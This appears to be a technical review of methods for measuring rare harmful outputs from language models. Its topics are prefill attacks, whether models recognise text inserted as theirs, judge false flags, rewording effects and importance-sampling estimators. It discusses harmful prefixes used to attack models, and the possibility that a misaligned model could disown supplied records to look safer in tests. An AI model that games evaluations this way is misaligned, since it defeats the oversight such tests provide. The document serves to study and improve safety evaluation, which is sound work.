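Tests on harmless tasks show why such a comparison is necessary. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all the coding records it was shown, including most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on coding records was 80% with one wording of the question and 52% with another. Its accuracy on ordinary chats was close to chance. GPT-5.2 did well on the chats but poorly on the coding records.

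Some models also used clues that had little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify coding work as their own if it had succeeded. When shown a successful solution written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini wrote that it remembered the whole thinking process.

When the researchers reloaded some records, a software fault added hidden tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. The program people used to read the records didn't show the tags, but the tested models received them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing them changed its rate of attribution by 24 percentage points on chat records and by a smaller amount, in the opposite direction, on coding records.

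Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, with or without one assistant message replaced. When asked how suspicious a message was, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced message above an original one about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 Mini did so only 34% of the time. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its responses. A tester therefore can't rule out prefill awareness just because a model doesn't mention it.

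### Asking whether the model meant it

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests. For each request, they supplied a compliant opening, let the model finish the answer, and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" They asked the same question about the model's normal response, which was often a refusal.

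Among requests where the prefill changed whether the response was safe, the models described the prefilled response as intended 25.3% of the time on average. They described only about 48% of their normal responses as intended, so many of the denials may reflect a general tendency to apologise when questioned rather than recognition that the response was unintended. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other to get a *recognition gap*.

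| Model | Claimed normal response | Claimed prefilled response | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |

Qwen3-4B disowned prefilled responses most often, but it also disowned most of its normal ones. Qwen3-14B distinguished the two far better. Larger models did not always do better, since the gap between the rates for prefilled and normal responses was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion-parameter one.

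When models denied meaning a response, their reasons mostly concerned safety or intention, not authorship. Llama usually cited its policies, Gemma a failure of its safety systems, and Qwen a lack of intent. To test whether harm was the cause, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the harmful opening with harmless, unrelated text of the same length. The gap disappeared in two Qwen models, which suggests that they had been reacting to harm. It grew in two Gemma models, perhaps because an answer that begins on an unrelated subject also looks accidental.

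Earlier work had identified a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and strongly affects refusal. The researchers then edited the weights of six models to remove this direction, and the recognition gap fell close to zero in all of them. Qwen3-14B's gap had been 74 points before the edit.

This is causal evidence that the answers depend on the refusal mechanism, but the effect isn't specific to the refusal direction in every model. Removing random directions also reduced the gap in four of the five models where the researchers tried it, and in Qwen3-14B it reduced the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did. The gap stayed roughly unchanged only in Gemma-3-27B. General knowledge scores barely changed, so the edits had not simply broken the models, but answers about intention may be sensitive to many kinds of internal disturbance.

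Training could improve these answers. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to teach nine models to claim their normal responses and disown prefilled ones. The gap between how often models claimed normal and prefilled responses widened in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, mainly because the models claimed more of their normal responses. The training did not carry over to a question about tampering. It also made most models more likely to continue after a harmful opening, by as much as 28.6 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B. When a larger model judged the responses, harmful ones increased in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and method.

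The training never directly rewarded the harmful text, because the loss covered only the model's later answer about that text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the side effect arises because the model uses the same parameters for both the text and the answer. Unlike recovery training, these examples let the harmful answer finish before the model comments on it, so they do not train it to stop partway through.

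### Why the self-reports seem to disagree

Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the misaligned records, while the open-weight models claimed a quarter of their prefilled answers as their own. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models, the questions, and the amount of text written by someone else all differed.

| Study | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 500 harmful tokens, given to Gemma-2-9B | Was the response harmful? | Yes, for 95% to 99% |
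| Wang and colleagues | Inserted reasoning about a harmless preference, given to Opus 4.5 | Did you write it all? | No, for about 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | Records of misaligned actions, given to Opus 4.5 | Did you write it? | No, for 88% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Answers with a supplied harmful opening, from ten models | Did you mean it? | Yes, for 25% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same kind of answers, from three larger Qwen3 models | Did anyone tamper with it? | No, almost always |

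In the misaligned records, the model had written none of the earlier assistant messages, so "not me" was the correct answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the model wrote most of the answer itself after a short supplied opening, so "I meant to say that" is not simply false, and "it was an accident" may just be an apology for harmful content. The question measures whether the model stands by the answer, not whether it knows who wrote it.

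The Qwen models show the difference most clearly. They often said they had not meant a harmful answer, but almost always denied that anyone had tampered with it. They denied tampering equally often for prefilled and normal responses, so the denial did not indicate whether a response had been prefilled. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the questions about ethics and power-seeking, where it rejected the inserted position but seldom said the text was not its own.

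Both studies fit the view that models register harmful or disagreeable content more reliably than they register authorship. Gemma-2-9B's success when asked about harm also supports this view, although that kind of self-check also flagged 20.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Detection also varies by model. Most of the open-weight models in Wang and colleagues' preference tests detected almost no insertions, so Nguyen and colleagues' results should not be taken as an estimate for Claude or other leading models.

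### The consequences for prefix tests

Prefill awareness mainly casts doubt on good results. A model that refuses after a supplied prefix may have reacted to the harm, the unfamiliar style or both, and only the reaction to harm is likely to help when the model writes the harmful text itself. Poor results are less doubtful, because the open-weight chat models that continued nearly every harmful prefix gained little protection from any awareness they had.

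A model would have difficulty exploiting this weakness deliberately and consistently. Wang and colleagues point out that a misaligned model would have to recognise every supplied record, object to it, and never object by accident to its own misaligned actions. But even without such a strategy, a model that is merely less likely to continue text in an unfamiliar style will look safer than it is.

Testers can reduce the problem by imitating the model's normal style and checking the exact text the software sends, including hidden tags. They can also ask the model whether it wrote the prefix, waiting until after it has responded so that the question doesn't affect the response. They can then compare how often it recovers from prefixes it disowned and from those it accepted as its own. Similar rates would be some evidence that awareness had not inflated the result. Wang and colleagues also recommend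 that developers track prefill awareness in their leading models, since a test that worked on one model may be less reliable on its successor.

A comparison with harmful text that the model produced in ordinary use is missing. Prefixes that the model writes on instruction aren't enough, because Opus 4.5 disowned about a third of the reasoning it had written that way. Testers would need to collect harmful starts from the model's ordinary responses, and a well-trained model produces very few.

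## What repeated ordinary sampling shows

Prefill awareness can't distort a test based on ordinary sampling, because the model writes the whole response itself. Testers send harmful requests, sample responses as a user would receive them, and count the violations. With a well-trained model they often find none, which suggests a low violation rate but provides almost no evidence about recovery.

### Why a clean test reveals so little

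The violation rate is the start rate $s$ times the continuation rate $c$, so when $s$ is low, two models can have nearly the same violation rate even if one recovers much more often. If each begins a harmful answer once in 100,000 responses ($s = 0.00001$), their violation rates differ by at most 0.00001, however much they differ in how often they continue.

| | Rarely recovers ($c = 0.9$) | Usually recovers ($c = 0.1$) |
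|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 0.000009 | 0.000001 |
| Average violations in 10,000 samples | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Chance of no violations in 10,000 samples | 91% | 99% |
| Average continuations in 100 prefix tests | 90 | 10 |

Both models will usually pass a test of 10,000 samples. In about 90% of such tests, a model with this start rate never begins a harmful answer, so the test doesn't show whether it would recover from one.

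A clean test does put an upper limit on the violation rate. If the rate is $v$, the chance of $n$ clean samples in a row is $(1-v)^n$. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves

$$v \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 samples the limit is about 0.0003, which is 33 times the true violation rate of the model that rarely recovers and 300 times that of the other model. The test puts no limit on the continuation rate. Even if the testers knew the start rate was 0.00001, dividing 0.0003 by it would give an upper limit of 30, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. With that knowledge, they would still need about 600,000 clean samples to conclude that the model continues less than half the time.

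A hundred prefix tests are easily enough to tell the two models apart. If a model continued the harmful response in 90 of them, its estimated continuation rate would be between about 82% and 95%, compared with about 5% to 18% if it continued in 10. But these estimates apply to the supplied prefixes, and a model may recover less often from harmful text it wrote itself.

The formula's start rate also has to count the first harmful passage wherever it appears, because harm can begin after a safe opening. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, studied a code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The model's initial refusal signal was fairly strong for 68 requests, but 52 of them still led to harmful continuations.

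Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, describe a more general quantity that needs no dividing line between starting and continuing. For any prefix, $g$ is the probability that the response will eventually contain the failure. It equals the average of $g$ over every possible next token $u$:

$$g(y_1, \ldots, y_t) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid y_1, \ldots, y_t)\; g(y_1, \ldots, y_t, u)$$

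$g$ is the violation rate before the first token and, after a harmful prefix, the continuation rate from that prefix. For the model that rarely recovers, a harmful opening would raise $g$ from 0.000009 to about 0.9, and a later refusal would lower it again. Long responses have too many possible continuations to compute $g$ exactly, but a prefix test in effect estimates it at one chosen point.

### From one answer to 10,000

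In the largest ordinary sampling experiment, Angell and colleagues compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0 for each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, or about three million answers per model. They did not try to trick the models. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
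| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts toward the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that the model usually gave harmful answers. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer on each try has a 63% chance of counting, and one that produces them half the time is almost certain to count. The final column therefore combines frequent failures with extremely rare ones.

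The two columns also differ in decoding method. Sampling at temperature 1.0 can produce harmful answers more often than greedy decoding, even with a single sample. In the reset-token experiments by Zhang, Chi and colleagues, switching from greedy decoding to one sample at temperature 1 raised the ordinary Gemma model's violation rate from 10.8% to 25.2%. But Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found no statistically significant difference between the two methods across several models and attacks, using temperature 0.7. Greedy answers were harmful 16.4% of the time and single samples 14.1%.

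Beyer and colleagues also sent Llama-3.1-8B 100 plain requests from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The model gave a harmful answer to 16% of them with greedy decoding and to 12% with one sample at temperature 1.0. The share that drew at least one harmful answer rose to 31% with 10 samples, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. For this model, the increase therefore came from repeated sampling rather than the change of decoding method.

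Angell and colleagues likewise found that the share of requests that models failed on kept rising as they drew more samples at a fixed temperature. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 samples per request.

Recovery training can slow the growth in harmful answers as more samples are drawn. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues drew ten samples per request, their ordinary Llama model gave at least one harmful answer to 66% of requests, compared with 16% for the version with a reset token. For Gemma, the figures were over 80% and 39%. Beyer and colleagues tested the version of Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover. At temperature 1.0, it failed on 1% of the HarmBench requests with one sample and on 9% with 1,000. They didn't test the original Llama 2 this way, so this result can't show how much the recovery training helped.

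### How many flagged answers are really harmful

If a judge checks 10,000 answers per request, wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, and makes its errors evenly across requests, it will mark about 63% of requests as failures even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. The next table shows the judge error rate that would be enough on its own to produce each of Angell and colleagues' results.

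| Model | Requests marked after 10,000 samples | Rate of false flags that would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

The table also shows that the judge's random errors affected fewer than one in 10,000 of Olmo's answers, since a rate that high would have led it to mark far more than 17.9% of the requests. But this limit may not hold for Llama's answers, because the two models write differently.

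Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and they used a fairly strict cut-off of 0.75, but they report no human check of the flagged answers and no false-flag rate for their data. One flagged answer they print, from Llama, contains a warning that forging a passport is illegal, followed by general steps "for educational purposes". The judge scored it at exactly 0.75, and a person might reasonably have flagged it or not.

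Two groups did have people check the same judge, though at a lower cut-off of about 0.5 and mostly on answers to adversarial prompts. Beyer and colleagues had two people review 400 flagged answers. The two reviewers agreed with the judge on 59% of the answers produced by greedy decoding, and on 54% of the answers that were the only one flagged among many samples.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers that the judge had flagged. They counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its information was wrong. By the paper's counts, 1,437 answers were harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of the judge's flags were correct. The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also reports that labels became less common as harmfulness increased, which fits the counts.

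If only 54% of the requests marked in the 10,000-sample experiment had a truly harmful answer, a rough correction gives shares of about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, 15% for Phi-4 and 10% for Olmo. If only 22% did, the shares would be about 16%, 6% and 4%. All of these are still well above the greedy results.

The correction may still be too generous for the safest models. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common real harm is. If the judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags a share $e$ of the safe ones, the share of correct flags is approximately

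$$\frac{v}{v+e}$$

If one in 50,000 safe answers is falsely flagged, nearly all flags are correct when 1% of answers are harmful. When one answer in 100,000 is harmful, a third of the flags are correct, and when one in ten million is harmful, about one flag in 200 is correct. The human checks used prompts designed to produce harmful answers, so real harm was probably much more common in those checks than in Olmo's ordinary responses.

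Judge errors can also make models look different when they aren't, a problem that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines for attack tests in general. Suppose two models each give one harmful answer in 100,000, but the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 50,000 from one model and one in 10,000 from the other. After 10,000 samples per request, the judge would flag at least one answer for about 26% of requests for the first model and 67% for the second. That gap is about as large as the one between Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B.

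At these rates, missed harm matters less than false flags. A judge that overlooks a fifth of harmful answers makes the measured rate a fifth too low, while false flags can make it many times too high. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the false flags grow in proportion. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows that a statistical test can allow for judge errors if testers have measured them, but that a poor enough judge cancels the benefit of a large sample. To show that false flags are rarer than one in 100,000, people would have to check about 300,000 safe answers and find no false flags.

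Having people read only the flagged answers would take much less work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before counting it as a failure. If each flag has a 54% chance of being right, independently of the others, three flags make it about 90% likely that at least one answer is harmful. At 22%, testers would need about ten flags to reach the same confidence. But flags on the same request may not be independent, because a judge that misclassifies one answer may misclassify similar ones. The paper also found that several judges often agreed on the wrong verdict, so adding more judges doesn't replace human readers.

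### Differences between requests and wordings

Some requests were much riskier than others for both versions of Zhang, Chi and colleagues' Llama model, a difference that the average violation rate hides. The ordinary version gave harmful answers in 14.4% of single samples. If every request had carried this same risk, ten samples would have produced at least one harmful answer for 79% of requests, but the actual figure was 66%. The version with a reset token gave harmful answers in 2.8% of single samples. Equal risk would have led to at least one harmful answer in ten samples for 25% of requests, compared with the actual 16%.

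Such differences can change the ranking of two models as the number of samples grows. Suppose model A answers harmfully half the time on 2% of requests, model B does so once in 1,000 answers on 70% of requests, and neither ever fails on the rest. Model A's average violation rate is 1%, against 0.07% for model B. Yet after 10,000 samples per request, model A has failed at least once on only 2% of requests and model B on about 70%. The average is more useful for estimating total harm, if users send all the requests equally often, while the share of requests with at least one failure is more useful for estimating what a persistent user could eventually obtain.

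Small changes in wording have similarly large effects. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting violations. They estimated the violation rate for each wording by importance sampling, which can measure rates too low to estimate by counting violations directly. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

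Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, so the researchers also sampled responses directly, using the riskiest wording of each of 100 requests. The table shows how many of these requests produced a harmful answer within 100 samples.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

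A change of wording could affect the start rate, the continuation rate or both, and the violation rate alone isn't enough to tell which. For the largest changes, though, the formula limits how much the continuation rate can explain. Phi-4's estimated violation rate rose about 200,000-fold. If the model had continued at least a tenth of its harmful starts under the original wording, a higher continuation rate could explain at most a tenfold increase, and the start rate would have to account for the rest. So rewording probably works mostly by making a harmful opening more likely.

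Testers therefore can't infer much from a clean result for one wording about how the model will answer the next user who asks for the same thing in different words. To find out whether the model can fail, they may do better to spread a fixed number of samples across many wordings than to sample thousands of answers to one. To estimate harm in ordinary use, they would also need to know how often people use each wording, which benchmark requests don't show.

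### Small rates at large volume

Angell and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It would produce one harmful answer a day on average, and none on about 37% of days. Yang and colleagues extend the point to agents, where a single failure could delete a production database. If more than a billion people ran agents continuously, failures with a probability of one in a billion would still occur.

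These calculations should use the number of relevant requests, not total traffic, since most users never ask for anything harmful. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The model that rarely recovers in the earlier example would then produce about nine violations a day, and the model that usually recovers would produce one. A test of 10,000 samples would probably find no violations from either model, but that result would also be compatible with as many as 300 violations a day.

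A large volume of requests also makes recovery measurable. At a million harmful requests a day, either model would begin about ten harmful answers daily, or 300 a month. If the company could identify those 300 answers, it could estimate the continuation rate to within about six percentage points. Outside researchers don't have access to this traffic.

### Counting recoveries in ordinary answers

To measure recovery directly, researchers would have to sample ordinary answers, find every one that began harmfully and record how it ended. No published study appears to have done this for a chat model's visible answers to plain requests.

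Angell and colleagues' samples may include many answers that begin to comply and then refuse, but readers can't identify them from the published results. The judge scores only complete answers, so it probably counts these as safe, along with answers that refuse from the first word.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made the closest measurement, counting how often reasoning models reached a safe answer after their own unsafe reasoning. But they used disguised requests chosen to cause failures, and the models recovered before or at the start of the visible answer.

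For visible answers, the best evidence is Yuan and colleagues' finding that Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardly ever refused after the first few tokens of its response. The requests in that study were also disguised, and the count doesn't show how many of the answers began harmfully.

Researchers could study recovery using plain requests if models start harmful answers often enough. If one answer in 10,000 started harmfully, the three million answers that Angell and colleagues drew from each model would include about 300 harmful starts. Researchers could look for them with a classifier that evaluates each answer as it unfolds.

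False flags would inflate the measured recovery rate, because an answer with a falsely flagged beginning usually ends safely and so looks like a recovery. Suppose the model continues 90% of its harmful starts, and the classifier finds all 313 but also flags one safe answer in 10,000. That would add about 313 false starts, nearly all with safe endings, and the model would seem to recover 55% of the time when its true rate was 10%. People would have to read the roughly 600 flagged beginnings to remove the false ones, which is manageable. If only one answer in 100,000 began harmfully, however, the same three million answers would contain only about 31 harmful starts, too few to estimate the recovery rate precisely.

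## Estimating violation rates too low to sample

A well-trained model may start harmful answers too rarely for testers to count them, while a less safe variant of the same model produces them half the time. Testers can sample responses from the variant and then correct for how much more likely it was than the original model to write each one. This is *importance sampling*, a standard way to measure rare events in finance and engineering.

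### Sampling from one model to measure another

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the tested model's probability of giving response $y$ to request $x$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the variant's. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The violation rate $v$ is the average of $h$ over the tested model's responses. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns it into an average over the variant's responses:

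$$v = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y)$$

Testers therefore draw $n$ responses from the variant and compute

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

A response's *weight* is its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the variant. If the variant writes a harmful response 1,000 times as often as the tested model does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a violation.

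Suppose there are only three possible responses.

| Response | Tested model | Variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

On average, 100 samples from the variant contain 20 copies of each harmful answer. The weights of all these copies add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 100 samples gives 0.0001, the tested model's true violation rate. A hundred samples from the tested model would contain no harmful answer 99% of the time. To bring the typical error down to 10% of the true rate, testers would need about 240 samples from the variant or about a million from the tested model.

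The estimate is correct on average as long as the variant can write every harmful response that the tested model can. Yang and colleagues show what determines how far a single estimate strays:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{v})}{v^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the variant's violation rate, and $D$ measures how differently the two models spread their probability among the harmful responses. $D$ is zero if the variant raises the probability of every harmful response by the same factor. In the example, $r$ is 0.4 and $D$ is 0.36, so the expression in brackets equals 2.4.

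$D$ is much harder to keep small for real responses, because the weight of a long response is the product of the ratios at all its tokens. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 190 million. Two harmful responses that the variant writes equally often can have very different weights, and one of them may then determine almost the whole estimate.

Importance sampling also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the tested model's responses, rightly or wrongly. Suppose the judge in the example wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000. A test of 1,000 samples from the variant contains about 600 refusals, so it has a 6% chance of including a false flag. Each refusal has a weight of 1.67, so one false flag adds about 0.0017 to the estimate, 17 times the true violation rate. Few flagged responses have large weights, so people can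 read the ones that do.

### An estimate that is also a prefix test

The variant doesn't have to write the whole response. Angell and colleagues let it write the first $t$ tokens and then had the tested model finish. From token $t+1$ onwards, the same model supplies both probabilities in the weight, so they cancel:

$$\frac{p(y_{\leq t} \mid x)\;p(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\leq t})}{q(y_{\leq t} \mid x)\;p(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\leq t})} = \frac{p(y_{\leq t} \mid x)}{q(y_{\leq t} \mid x)}$$

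The weight now depends only on the first $t$ tokens, which makes it less variable. Each sample is also a prefix test, since the tested model continues from an opening that another model wrote. If $g(y_{\leq t})$ is the probability that a response with this opening ends up harmful, the violation rate is

$$v = \mathbb{E}_{y_{\leq t} \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y_{\leq t} \mid x)}{q(y_{\leq t} \mid x)}\; g(y_{\leq t})\right]$$

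An ordinary prefix test averages $g$ over the prefixes the experimenter chose, without accounting for how likely the tested model was to begin with each one. The weight adds that information.

This can change the result a lot. Suppose the variant writes two kinds of harmful opening, and its safe openings never lead to harm.

| Opening | Tested model writes it | Variant writes it | Weight | Tested model continues |
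|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 1 in 1,000,000 | 40% | 0.0000025 | 90% |
| Hesitant | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.001 | 20% |

In a plain prefix test on the variant's harmful openings, the tested model would continue 76% of them. It continues only 21% of the harmful openings it writes itself, nearly all of which are hesitant. The plain test would therefore make the model look worse at recovering than it is, and with other numbers it could make a model look better. The weights correct for the borrowed prefixes in both cases, provided the variant writes enough openings of the kinds the tested model writes.

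The switching point also limits what the test can find. If harm begins after token $t$, testers would see it about as rarely as in ordinary samples, because the variant hasn't made it more common. Switching later would catch more of these cases, but the weights would vary more. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to find the switching point and other variant settings that together gave the steadiest estimates.

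### Checking the estimates against direct counts

For the StrongREJECT requests, Angell and colleagues compared importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. The two generally agreed for all five models. Importance sampling matched the direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate violation rates near 0.0001. They found similar savings when they measured flattery and invented facts in two of the models, and the advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

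The comparison is weakest for the rarest violations, where the method would be most useful. At a violation rate of 0.0001, 10,000 direct samples contain one violation on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the direct count was zero, so the remaining counts for the rarest violations are too high on average.

Some published estimates are far too low to check by counting violations in sampled responses. Phi-4's estimated violation rate for one request about making someone feel inferior is about five in a trillion. At that rate, testers would have to draw around 200 billion ordinary responses to expect one violation, so the figure is best read as "extremely low".

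The method also requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that later versions might need only prefilling and token probabilities, which would let more outsiders use the method. But few commercial services offer both, and Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from its newer models.

### Following a trend towards the tested model

Testers can also measure how the violation rate falls as a model becomes more like the tested one, instead of reweighting the variant's responses. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, *logit-path extrapolation*. It uses a series of blends between a less safe variant and the tested model. Testers measure the violation rate for the blends in which violations are common, fit a straight line to its logarithm and extend the line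 to the tested model.

Suppose three equally spaced blends have violation rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and the tested model lies two steps further along. The line then predicts a rate of one in 100,000. If the true slope over those last two steps is 10% steeper or shallower, the prediction is wrong by a factor of about 1.6, and the error grows the further the line is extended. No theory guarantees a straight line, but the method's developers observed one in their data for rates below about 50%.

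They tested the method on Qwen3-4B, using HarmBench requests that the model had never complied with in 100 responses. The task was to pick out the requests that it would comply with at least once in 100,000 responses. Logit-path extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. This saving applies to ranking requests by risk, and the test doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, but in this test the variant wrote the entire response, without the switch that makes the weights steadier.

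ALE, the method Reichherzer and colleagues propose, needs judged responses at only one point on the line. In their running example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write a safer comparison of two secret codes, so that the running time reveals nothing about the secret. Samples of 2,000 responses from before fine-tuning and 2,000 from after typically contained no failures, so the testers couldn't tell whether the training had made failures rarer.

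Let $\alpha$ be a setting that produces models with more frequent failures as it increases, and let $P(\alpha)$ be the failure rate at that setting. The slope of the line follows from the failing responses alone:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y \mid x) \;\middle|\; y \text{ fails}\right]$$

The logarithm of the failure rate changes as fast as the log-probability of the average failing response. The token probabilities show how quickly each response becomes less likely, so a single batch gives both a point on the line and its slope. To decide where to measure, Reichherzer and colleagues first scan many settings using only the KL divergence between models, which requires no judge. In the running example, they chose a setting where 124 of 1,024 responses failed.

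They compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 in short expressions like this one and 12 in longer pieces of code. ALE came within a factor of three in 37 cases, and its typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, where a direct count can require hundreds of thousands of responses. Compared with importance sampling, ALE mainly reduces the number of responses that must be judged. On the short expressions, it required judging about 14,300 responses, compared with 56,100 for a version of importance sampling, but it generated almost as many responses in total.

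Programs checked the code in each response to determine whether the response had failed. Identifying harmful chat answers requires a judge that can make mistakes, so ALE might be less accurate for them.

### Reaching one in a billion

Yang and colleagues' method, *Iterative Unalignment*, uses importance sampling but trains a separate sampling model for each event and penalizes it for moving too far from the tested model. They call the tested model the "base model" even if it has had safety training, which most alignment papers do not do.

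Yang and colleagues evaluated it on 319 events in outputs of 10 to 50 tokens from two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the output. At each step of an ordinary response, the model assigns that token a probability, even if it then writes a different one. They added up these probabilities until the token appeared, then averaged the sums over many responses. This average approaches the exact rate as the number of responses grows, so they could check estimates for events as rare as one in a billion without waiting for them to happen.

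For single-token events rarer than one in ten million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, even counting training. With only 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for these events in GPT-2 were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. That is imprecise, but precise enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

The saving is large mostly because direct sampling needs so many responses when an event is very rare. Training a sampling model for a single-token event took 38,400 responses, which is more than necessary if the event is common enough to count directly. For one event with a rate of about one in 10,000, in which three words had to appear in order, Iterative Unalignment needed more than twice as many responses as direct sampling. The saving was also smaller for complicated events. It was only 11-fold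 for an event in which three words could appear in any order, which had a rate of about four in a million.

A harmful answer is even more complicated, because it can take many forms and can't be predicted from the probability of any single token. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no realistic failures have verified rates precise enough to test an estimator against.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites the end of a response and tends to keep changes that move a chosen score in the desired direction. The paper uses it to study how often a very small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on single-token events, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000.

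| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Lowest rate checked | Saving over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The tested model's weights | The variant often writes the tested model's kinds of failure | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Logit-path extrapolation | Next-token scores from the tested model and a less safe variant | The log of the rate follows a straight line | About 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30 times fewer samples, for ranking requests |
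| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | The weights, and a training signal for each event | The signal leads to all the important forms of the event | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing for the rarest single-token events |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two versions of a fine-tuned model | The line stays straight from the measured point to the tested model | A few in 100,000 | About 1,000 judged responses, where counting can take hundreds of thousands |

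The savings aren't directly comparable because they are for different tasks and count different resources. All the methods require more access than ordinary users of a commercial model have, but a developer could apply any of them to its own models.

### When the variant fails in a different way

A less safe variant can fail often and still be a poor guide to how the tested model fails. Suppose the tested model gives harmful answer A once in 100,000 responses and harmful answer B nine times in 100,000, while the variant gives A in half of its responses but B only once in 10,000.

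A test of 1,000 samples from this variant contains about 500 copies of A, each with a tiny weight. About 90% of such tests contain no copy of B, and their estimate is about 0.00001, a tenth of the true rate. When B does appear, its weight of 0.9 raises the estimate to about nine times the true rate. The method is correct on average over many tests, but almost no single test comes close to the true rate.

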